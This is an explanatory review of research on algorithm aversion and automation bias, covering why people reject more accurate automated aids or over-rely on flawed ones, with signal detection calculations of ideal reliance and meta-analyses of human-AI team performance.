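# Algorithm aversion and automation bias: why people reject better machine judgements and accept worse ones

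## Relying on a machine's judgement: the basic terms and the puzzle

Algorithm aversion is the preference for a human judge over an algorithm that is at least as good, especially after a person has seen the algorithm err. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Work on aversion grew mostly out of research on forecasting and clinical diagnosis, and work on automation bias mostly out of aviation, but both concern a person who has to make a decision and has an automated aid, a machine that gives its own judgement on the matter. The aid may be an alarm in a cockpit, a formula that predicts which prisoners will break parole, or a program that looks for a human figure in a photograph. People reject good aids and follow bad ones, so a theory of either habit has to be compatible with the other.

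*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which most people refused to rely on a machine that was better than they were. College students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each answer they saw an automated aid's verdict. At the end, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly drawn trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, where the aid had made half as many errors as the student, 67% did.

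The sums were small. If a student is right 70% of the time and the aid makes half as many errors, the aid is right 85% of the time, and ten trials earn an average of $3.50 for the student's answers and $4.25 for the aid's. Still, the students could see the figures, and most chose the lower one.

The same report opens with an accident of the opposite kind. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. Two beacons matched, and the computer listed the one at Bogotá first. The crew took the first entry out of habit, and the aircraft began to turn towards a point several dozen miles behind it and flew into a mountain shortly afterwards.

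### Use, misuse and disuse

The usual vocabulary for these failures comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about automation in general, from autopilots to alarms. They define *use* as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which appears as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and *disuse* is neglect or under-use. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

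Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe real cases of both misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a warning system catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of flights that have none. Over 100,000 flights, it gives 99 true warnings and 999 false ones. About ten alarms in eleven are false, even though the system is right 99% of the time both when there is a fault and when there isn't. A crew that learns to ignore the alarms will eventually ignore a true one. The problem begins when a designer sets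 the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is.

Dzindolet and colleagues judge over-reliance and under-reliance against what a rational decision maker would do. Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the greatest gain or the smallest loss, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better. By these definitions, refusing an aid is not always a mistake. In one of the photograph experiments, some students learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, and 71% of them explained their bet on themselves by saying they would earn no more by relying on the aid. They were right, so their choice was not disuse, but that reason did not apply to the 81% in the opening case.

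### Trust and reliance

Trust is something a person believes or feels about an aid, while reliance is what the person does with its judgement, so trust may not fully explain why people rely on some machines and reject others. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with logs of behaviour, which record, for instance, how long an operator leaves the automation running, or how often the operator accepts or overrides its recommendations.

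A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), used both kinds of measure. It starts from Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Seventeen military aviators each completed four five-minute trials on a simulator, handling four tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others. They filled in a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and another on their trust in this particular system after each trial.

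Aviators who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in the system. Neither measure of trust predicted how long they left the automation on, and neither did the system's reliability. But the aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications, and they accepted the system's prompts to automate more often when they felt heavily loaded. Those who left the automation on longer scored better on the tasks, so using it little probably hurt performance.

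However, with only seventeen participants, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Their result is best read as a warning against treating a questionnaire as a measure of behaviour.

Experiments by Lee and Moray, cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, also suggest why people's opinions of a machine may not match their use of it. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could work each subsystem by hand or automatically. Their use of the automation followed their estimate of its ability *relative to their own*. Dzindolet and colleagues call the result of this comparison the aid's perceived utility. Someone can think well of a machine and still leave it off because he thinks he is better at the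 task. The aviators' questionnaires covered only their opinions of the machine.

### The record of statistical against human prediction

Disuse leads to worse judgements only where the aid is better than the person. Psychologists have been comparing the two for about a century on one large class of judgements, predictions about people from a file of information.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, begin with what they take to be the earliest comparison of the two kinds of prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were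 slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two inputs, an aptitude test and the school record. The counsellors had both figures, as well as an interview, a personality inventory, further tests and an eight-page form about the student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

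Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. According to Grove and Meehl's later account, the statistical method did as well as or better than the clinician in every one. Meehl had at first counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. The book caused some anxiety among clinicians and led to a long series of further comparisons.

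Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled that literature in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. On average the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians, and they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl give the count behind the upper figure, treating a gap as decisive if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the human judge. The eight had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. In most of the studies the clinician had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinician. Years of experience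 and professional training made little or no difference.

Later writers sometimes state the result too strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the paper that named the phenomenon, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey write that algorithms are more accurate across the vast majority of forecasting tasks. The 136 studies support the weaker claim that algorithms are very rarely worse and are clearly better about half the time. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is generally cheaper, which is a fair reason to use it but not evidence that it is more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found a modest advantage, "somewhat greater accuracy for statistical methods".

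Grove and colleagues included only predictions of human behaviour and health, such as diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. Each study compared ways of combining facts that someone had already gathered. Meehl insisted on this distinction between gathering data and combining them, and Grove and Lloyd call it crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. People are often still essential for gathering the data. For example, one formula, a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock, used ratings that drew on psychiatric examination, some of them highly interpretive. It correctly predicted the outcome for about 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 52%.

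So these studies do not cover machines that have to find their own evidence in a moving scene, as an automated driver does. They do not cover moral decisions either, because each study needed an outcome that showed afterwards who had been right. They also compare formulas with people working without them, so they do not show how well people do when they have the formula's answer and may overrule it.

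### How the experiments differ

Experiments on whether people will use a superior aid differ in a few design choices, and these differences often explain results that seem to conflict.

One is the identity of the human rival. In the photograph experiments, participants chose between the machine and themselves, and people can bet on themselves for reasons unrelated to machines. Dzindolet and colleagues ran a version in which some students had a human aid, an earlier participant. When students explained in writing why they had bet on themselves, about 44% of those with a human aid cited an obligation to rely on their own work, compared with 17% of those with a machine. One wrote that being paid for his or her own performance seemed more "fair". To isolate attitudes to machines, an experimenter has to offer a choice between the machine and another person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested both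 comparisons in separate forecasting experiments, and participants chose the algorithm more readily over a stranger than over themselves. If the rival is an expert, respect for training becomes another motive, though on Grove and Meehl's evidence training is a poor guide to who predicts best.

Experimenters also decide what participants see before they choose. Participants who have seen no results can rely only on their expectations. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore divided participants into four groups, who saw the results of the algorithm's forecasts, their own, both, or neither. The form of the feedback may matter too. Showing each forecast beside the true outcome makes every error visible, while a total at the end shows how the algorithm and the participant compare overall.

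Payment is meant to make people choose as they would if the outcome mattered to them. In many studies, participants earn nothing and only give an opinion, and even when they are paid, the payment rule can affect their choice. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the true value and others a dollar for each forecast within 20. The easier target made people less willing to use the algorithm. It barely changed their confidence in the algorithm but gave them more confidence in themselves.

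Finally, the outcome measured may be an attitude, such as a confidence rating, or an act, such as a bet. The two can differ even within one experiment. Participants who had seen the algorithm's results gave it and the human forecaster similar ratings, but most of them still bet on the human.

Ratings and bets come in different units, so researchers who compare studies convert results to an *effect size*. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In the first experiment of Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.04 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.86. People who had seen the algorithm's results rated it at 2.49, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The difference is −0.55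 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.79, so *d* is about −0.70. The minus sign means that confidence shifted from the machine towards the human.

By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.70 places the average person who had seen the algorithm's results below about three quarters of those who had not. *d* measures how far opinion moved relative to how much people differ anyway, but not how much money the shift costs them. In that experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the algorithm's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

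## How to tell whether someone relies on an aid too little or too much

Someone relies on an aid too little or too much if they would do better by relying on it more or less. For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a photograph contains a soldier, researchers can calculate the best use that person could make of the aid with signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions on uncertain evidence. They need to know how well the person and the aid can each detect soldiers, how often the photographs contain one, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

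### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a picture contains a soldier, the answer "present" is a hit and "absent" is a miss. When it doesn't, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of pictures with a soldier that a viewer gets right, and the false alarm rate is the share of pictures without one that the viewer gets wrong. A high hit rate proves little by itself, since a viewer who always answers "present" has a hit rate of 100%.

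The theory therefore treats how readily viewers answer "present" separately from how well they can tell the two kinds of picture apart. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a soldier. Soldier pictures give more on average, but both kinds vary, and some empty pictures give more evidence than some soldier pictures. The viewer picks a cutoff, the *criterion*, and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

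If the evidence from each kind of picture follows a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the viewer. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the curves, and it is negative when the viewer is lenient, that is, quick to answer "present". Researchers work out both from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

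d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose a viewer has a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31%. Then d′ is 1 and c is 0, and the viewer is right 69% of the time. If the same viewer lowers the cutoff by half a standard deviation, the hit rate rises to 84% and the false alarm rate to 50%. Sensitivity (d′) is still 1, because the viewer can tell the pictures apart as well as before. If half the pictures contain soldiers, the viewer is now right 67% of the time.

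A lenient criterion can still be the best one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. The viewer should answer "present" when the evidence favours a soldier by more than a ratio called β:

β = (odds against a soldier) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a miss)

When the odds are even and both errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the best cutoff is at the midpoint. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, β is ½, and the viewer should answer "present" even when the evidence slightly favours an empty picture.

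### The ideal user of a yes-or-no aid

Suppose half the pictures contain soldiers, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and an aid is right 93% of the time about both kinds of picture. When the aid answers "present", the odds that there is a soldier rise from even to about 13 to 1 (93 to 7). The ideal user then becomes very lenient about answering "present", and answers "absent" only if their own evidence favours an empty picture by more than 13 to 1. When the aid answers "absent", the ideal user becomes equally strict about answering "present".

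Robinson and Sorkin set out this *contingent-criterion* model in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the most common account of how people use such aids. How far the cutoff should move also depends on the user's own sensitivity, d′. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment by McCarley and others, gives the best cutoff as ln(β)/d′.

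A user whose d′ is 1 is right 69% of the time alone. After the aid answers "present", β is 7/93, or about 0.075. Its logarithm is −2.59, so the user's cutoff should move to 2.59 standard deviations below the midpoint. The average empty picture gives evidence half a standard deviation below the midpoint, and only 1.8% of empty pictures fall below the new cutoff. So when the aid wrongly answers "present", the ideal user repeats its mistake 98.2% of the time. When the aid is right, the average picture gives evidence 3.09 standard deviations above the cutoff, and the ideal user wrongly overrules the aid 0.1% of the time. The same figures apply when the aid answers "absent".

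The aid makes about 700 mistakes on 10,000 pictures. The ideal user corrects 13 of them and changes 9 of the aid's 9,300 right answers to wrong ones. The ideal user therefore gets 93.04% right, compared with 93.00% for someone who copies the aid without looking at the pictures.

The user's own judgement adds more when the user and the aid are closer in ability. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest sensitivity (d′) that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. If the person's d′ is 1 and the aid's is 2, the maximum is about 2.06. If both have a d′ of 1, the maximum is about 1.3, which means they are right 74% of the time together, compared with 69% for each alone. These figures assume that, for a given kind of picture, the user's evidence is unrelated to the aid's. In practice, both may struggle with the same dark or blurred photographs, which makes the gain smaller.

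Faults are so rare in the earlier cockpit example that the odds are still about 10 to 1 against one after an alarm sounds. If a needless response is as bad as a missed fault, the ideal crew would still want strong evidence of its own before acting. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, β falls to about 0.1, and the crew should act on the alarm unless it has strong evidence that nothing is wrong. So we can't tell whether ignoring alarms is disuse until we know how much worse a miss is than a needless response.

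### Influence and over-reliance

The ideal user errs about a thousand times as often when the aid is wrong as when it is right, and any user who gives a good aid some weight will err more often when it is wrong. This pattern therefore shows that the aid influences someone, but not that it influences them too much.

The table gives results for users who all have a d′ of 1 but shift their cutoffs by different amounts after the aid's answer. It assumes even odds and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

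| Shift from the midpoint | Errors where the aid is right | Errors where the aid is wrong | Right overall with a 93% aid | Right overall with a 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 31% | 31% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.41 (ideal for the 60% aid) | 18% | 46% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| 1.29 | 4% | 79% | 91.1% | 66.4% |
| 2.59 (ideal for the 93% aid) | 0.1% | 98% | 93.04% | 60.7% |
| Always copies the aid | 0% | 100% | 93.0% | 60.0% |

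Someone who shifts by 1.29 would do better by relying more on the 93% aid, even though they repeat 79% of the aid's mistakes, which looks like blind acceptance. With the 60% aid, the same shifts make them do worse than if they had ignored it. We therefore can't tell from the error rates in the middle columns whether someone is relying on an aid too little (disuse) or too much (misuse).

Yet many researchers define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses this definition and defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the ideal user of the 93% aid over-relies on it in 98% of the cases where it is wrong. The definition is useful for measuring whether people can pick out the aid's mistakes, but someone with a d′ of 1 mostly can't, and should follow the aid anyway.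 The same problem affects studies of automation bias that count how often people follow a machine's wrong answer, unless the studies also show that people should have given the machine less weight.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this way of scoring people "outcome-graded" and objects that it depends on whether the advice later turned out to be correct. It proposes "strategy-graded" reliance instead, which counts people as relying appropriately when they defer to an aid they can expect to outperform them. This is close to the rational decision maker that Dzindolet and colleagues used as their standard. It works well when either the person or the aid is much better than the other. When they are about equally good, people do best to weigh both judgements, because deferring to one loses some accuracy.

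Meyer and Kuchar use a finer measure, which divides the distance between a person's two cutoffs (one for each answer from the aid) by the ideal distance. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a lower ratio means the person gives the aid too little weight, and a higher one means too much. They call this ratio the person's level of trust, though it measures reliance. Giving a poor aid too little weight does almost no harm, but giving it too much can leave the user worse off than working alone. Giving a very good aid too little weight makes the person and the aid together do worse than the aid alone.

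How often someone accepts an aid's advice matters less than how much worse their decisions are as a result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives the example of a person and an AI that are both useless, where every level of reliance leads to about the same payoff. The paper therefore measures payoffs and splits the shortfall from the ideal into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. Someone could follow a 93%-accurate aid on exactly the right share of trials and still do badly by overruling it when it was right.

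*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that people who can't tell when an aid is likely to be wrong should routinely accept its advice or routinely ignore it, because considering the advice case by case is counterproductive.

### How people compare with the ideal

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments to see how close people come to the ideal, with 40, 37 and 36 participants recruited at Flinders University in Australia. Participants judged whether a square of random dots, split 52 to 48 between orange and blue or the reverse, was mostly orange or mostly blue. After practice, each participant judged 100 squares alone and 100 with an aid whose answer appeared just before the picture. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they could disagree with it. After every trial, participants learned whether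 they had been right.

Participants' accuracy, measured as the average of their hit and correct-rejection rates, was about 84% alone and about 90% with the aid. The aid helped, but they would have done better by copying it every time. An ideal user of the aid with the participants' typical sensitivity, a d′ of about 2, would have been right about 95% of the time.

Across the three experiments, the aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54, but they still finished 0.69 below the ideal user, so they got a bit less than half of the available benefit. They also finished 0.29 below what they would have scored by always going with whichever was better, themselves or the aid (95% interval 0.17 to 0.41). Their estimated cutoffs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The cutoffs averaged −0.54 after the aid's "yes" (for orange), where the ideal was −1.19, and 0.60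 after its "no", where the ideal was 1.19.

Two changes to the design made little difference. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number that showed how strong its evidence was. Participants could in principle have used this to do better than the ideal user of a plain yes-or-no aid, by overruling the aid mainly when its evidence was weak, but they seem to have ignored the number. In the third experiment, they also gained or lost five points on each trial, and the benefit from the aid was about the same as before. The points weren't worth any money, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of stronger incentives.

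The averages don't show how individuals made their decisions. Nearly everyone may have shifted the cutoff too little, or people may have copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on others, in proportions that differed greatly from person to person. The two accounts fitted the data about equally well, and Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first as more plausible. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) addressed the same question with two experiments in which participants judged from numerical readings. In the best-fitting account, people sometimes shifted their cutoff too little and sometimes just deferred to the aid.

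If people shift too little, they should waste more of an aid's value as it gets more reliable, because a more reliable aid calls for a bigger shift. For a user with a d′ of 1, the ideal shift is 0.41 with a 60% reliable aid, 1.73 with an 85% reliable aid and 3.18 with a 96% reliable aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested aids with these three reliabilities in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. Only the two better aids improved participants' performance, but participants still performed far below the ideal with them. They came close to the ideal with the 60% aid, from which even an ideal user gains little.

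Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, also varied the difficulty of the task. The study, printed in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* in June 2026, used data collected from 127 participants in 2023. Everyone worked both with and without an aid, while task difficulty and the aid's reliability differed between participants. Performance with the aid was always below the ideal, and furthest below it when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The loss of accuracy was substantial. Difficulty matters because a harder task lowers the person's d′, and under the formula for the ideal cutoff, a lower d′ requires a bigger shift. With an aid that is 93% reliable, the ideal shift is 1.29 for a user with a d′ of 2 and twice that for a user with a d′ of 1.

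People also shift their criterion too little when no machine is involved, so these results may not reflect distrust of machines. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people adjusted too little to how common a signal was or to the consequences of their mistakes, a habit that psychologists call "sluggish beta". The same habit can also lead people to rely too much on an aid. In two experiments on a simulated production task, a red or green light warned participants about the state of the system. Participants gave too little weight to informative lights and kept responding to lights that had no connection with the system. A person who adjusts too little to an aid's quality will tend to underuse good aids and overuse bad ones, even without any particular view of machines.

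There is some evidence that people work less efficiently with machine aids than with human partners. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid that had a d′ of 3 were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This doesn't show that people discounted the aid because it was a machine. Two people are often closer in skill than a person and such a good aid, and the 2020 and 2025 experiments found that people fall furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid is very good.

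### People with AI against the better of the two

All these experiments used simple perceptual or numerical tasks, with aids whose reliability the experimenters chose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered a much wider range of work, 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. They report the results in Hedges' *g*, which is the effect size *d* corrected for small samples. A positive value here means the combination did better.

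The combinations did clearly better than people alone (average *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure is an average over studies with very different results. The combination beat both the person and the AI in studies where the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI in studies where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

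In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who accepted every answer would do exactly as well as the AI. So where the AI was better than the person, and the two together did worse than the AI alone, overruling the AI must have done more harm than good. That is disuse, although the averages don't show whether people overruled the AI too often or in the wrong cases.

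Vaccaro and colleagues contrast two tasks from one study. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

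The bird result also shows the limits of the ideal-user calculation. If we treat the task as a choice between two equally likely answers, an ideal user who is right 81% of the time and has an independent aid that is right 73% of the time can reach only about 84%. The participants reached 90%, so the assumptions can't all have held. Perhaps the AI's mistakes were on birds that people found easy. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of picture, so they would have known when to doubt it.

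Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and somewhat better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 results and isn't significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Showing people the AI's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

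The size of the overall loss may depend on the period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone show no overall effect in either direction. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update of the earlier review, found the same pattern in newer research. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers. The update included only experiments with generative AI, and almost none of its studies had been in the earlier review. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measure of the AI alone. In that group, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

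The automated method calls for some caution because Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The research itself has a more serious gap, since more than nine in ten of the comparisons show whether AI helped people but can't show whether people would have done even better by leaving the task to it.

Average performance is also not always the right measure. Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a rare mistake can be extremely harmful in areas such as radiology and bail decisions, and it may be worth keeping a person in the process who prevents such mistakes even if average performance gets slightly worse. In signal detection terms, the costs in β are then far from equal, and someone who often overrules a very accurate aid may be using it well.

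## What people expect of human and automated aids, and what they do with them

In the soldier-detection experiments, which Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and Lloyd Dawe ran with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, the students began by expecting a machine to find the soldiers far more reliably than a person would. Yet when they later had to choose whose answers to rely on, they were more likely to refuse a superior machine than a superior person. This counts against the simple explanation that disuse happens because people expect little of machines.

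### What the students expected

The photographs showed terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half of the 200 or so pictures contained one soldier, who was easy to see in some and well camouflaged in others. Some students learned that their aid was a "contrast detector", a computer routine that quickly scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. When the routine calculated that a soldier was probably there, the screen showed "present" and a red circle. Otherwise it showed "absent" and a green circle. Other students learned that their aid's answers came from the previous participant. Both groups were warned that the aid was not perfect.

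Dzindolet and colleagues asked the students how many mistakes their aid would make on the next 200 pictures. On average, students with the machine expected 14.19 mistakes and students with the human aid expected 46.17. That is an expected accuracy of about 93% for the machine and 77% for the person, where guessing gives 50%. If an aid errs equally often on pictures with and without a soldier, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 2.9 for the machine and 1.5 for the person, so students expected the machine to be about twice as sensitive.

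Dzindolet and colleagues call this expectation a *bias toward automation*. Despite the similar name, it differs from automation bias, because someone can expect a machine to be excellent and still check every answer.

The word "bias" may be too strong, because the students had no information about either aid and a real contrast detector might well be right 93% of the time. But the result surprised researchers in the field, because earlier work, including a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry, had found that people tend to start with negative expectations of automation.

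A student who really believed the 93% figure, and was much less accurate alone, should have done almost exactly what the machine advised.

### What they chose

In the betting experiments, students saw the aid's verdict on each photograph only after they had answered and rated their confidence, so they couldn't use it to answer. They could benefit from the aid only at the end, when they chose whether its answers or their own would earn the cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had just learned that the machine was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. In the study by Moes and colleagues, where the aid had made half as many errors as the student, 67% did so. These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that people resist an aid more when it is better.

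Both figures describe a choice between the student and the machine, so they don't show how many students would have refused help from a person with the same record. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) made that comparison in an article covering three experiments with nearly 275 students. Students tended to rely on themselves whichever aid they had. They reported favouring automated aids over human ones, but underused the automated aids more.

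The 2002 article is very likely a fuller account of the data in the 2001 report, so we should count the two as one body of evidence. The 2001 report credits the expectations and the 81% to a 1999 paper, which contained at least three studies. The 2002 article has the same four authors as that paper, the same kind of task and three experiments. The study by Moes and colleagues is separate, although Pierce and Beck also worked on it.

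The students preferred their own answers to anyone else's, and they were somewhat more reluctant to accept a machine's answers than a person's. Only the second tendency is specific to machines, and we can't judge its strength from the 81%, because that figure reflects both.

### The reasons they gave

The students explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they did not rely on the aid because they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Others cited a moral obligation to rely on their own work, a reason given by 44% of students with a human aid and 17% of those with a machine.

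This obligation can't explain why students disused the machine more than the human aid. By itself, it should have made them refuse the human aid more often, perhaps because taking a reward for another student's work feels more like cheating than using a tool does. Whatever kept students from relying on the machine must have outweighed this effect.

In the experiment where the aid had made about as many mistakes as the student, most students said, correctly, that they would gain nothing by switching. That doesn't explain why they chose the aid less often than themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control, and the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people will behave illogically to keep that illusion.

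Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that help sort these reasons. An operator makes a recognition error by not noticing that there is a choice between automation and manual control. An operator makes an appraisal error by misjudging how well each option would do, as when a student underrates the machine. An operator makes an action error by knowingly picking the option with the lower expected outcome, as when a student accepts that the machine is better but wants to earn the coupons personally.

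Better information can reduce disuse caused by appraisal errors, but it does little for someone who already knows the machine is better. Students who had seen the error counts should have known the machine was better, unless they disbelieved the figures, so a good share of the 81% may have made action errors. If a student values earning a prize themselves more than the extra 75 cents or so, choosing their own answers isn't obviously irrational. But an army that wants its soldiers to find the enemy has no such reason to accept the less accurate answers.

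The students' written reasons are also weak evidence of why they chose as they did. They gave them after choosing, and people often justify a choice with reasons that had little influence on it.

### Perceived utility

Dzindolet and colleagues seek to explain why people misjudge good aids. They start from the finding that operators of a simulated plant based their use of automation on how its ability compared with their own. They describe how a person makes that comparison as follows.

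The person forms an estimate of the aid's reliability. This depends on how reliable the aid really is, but the bias toward automation raises it, especially before the person has seen the aid work. The person also estimates their own reliability, and here self-serving biases raise the figure, since people tend to overestimate their own abilities. The person then compares the two estimates. In its simplest form:

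perceived utility = perceived reliability of the aid − perceived reliability of oneself

The person tends to rely on the aid if the result is positive and tends not to if it is negative. Overestimating the aid's utility leads to misuse, and underestimating it leads to disuse.

Suppose a student is right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, so the aid's true advantage is 15 points. The student believes she is right 80% of the time. If she expects the aid to be right 93% of the time, its perceived utility is +13 points and she relies on it. If a few mistakes then lower her estimate of the aid to 75%, its perceived utility falls to −5 points and she stops. Even if a designer then improved the aid, she would not rely on it while her estimate of it stayed below 80%.

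Dzindolet and colleagues use this threshold to explain why studies differ on whether people rely more on more reliable automation. Riley, and later Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, found that they do. But in a soldier-detection experiment with aids that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, students did not rely more on the better aids. Perhaps the students didn't consider even the better aids more reliable than themselves.

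That explanation is hard to test unless researchers also measure what people think of themselves and the aid, because either result could otherwise fit the theory. The threshold suits an either-or choice, such as a bet or a switch between manual and automatic control, but it doesn't predict how much weight someone will give to an aid's answer when they can combine it with their own evidence.

The theory does suggest why people may misjudge an aid when nobody tells them the right answers. Someone who trusts their own eyes will count every disagreement as the machine's mistake. If the same student and aid make unrelated mistakes, they disagree on 36 of every 100 pictures. The aid is right on about 25.5 of those and the student on 10.5, but if she thinks she is always right, the aid appears to be right only 64% of the time. An aid that makes half as many mistakes as she does then appears less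 accurate than she really is.

Feedback partly corrects this impression. In a further study with the same task, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students after each picture, at the end, or both how much better the contrast detector had done, and this reduced disuse. However, the 81% had also heard a final tally, so a tally is not enough for many people.

### Effort and rewards

Perceived utility may also affect how hard someone works. People who think the aid is much better than they are may feel dispensable and make less effort, as people sometimes do in groups. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people listed uses for an object, either alone or in groups of nine. Group members came up with fewer uses than people working alone when the object was a knife, which is easy, but not when it was a detached doorknob, which is harder. The evidence comes from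 groups of people, so applying it to machines is an inference.

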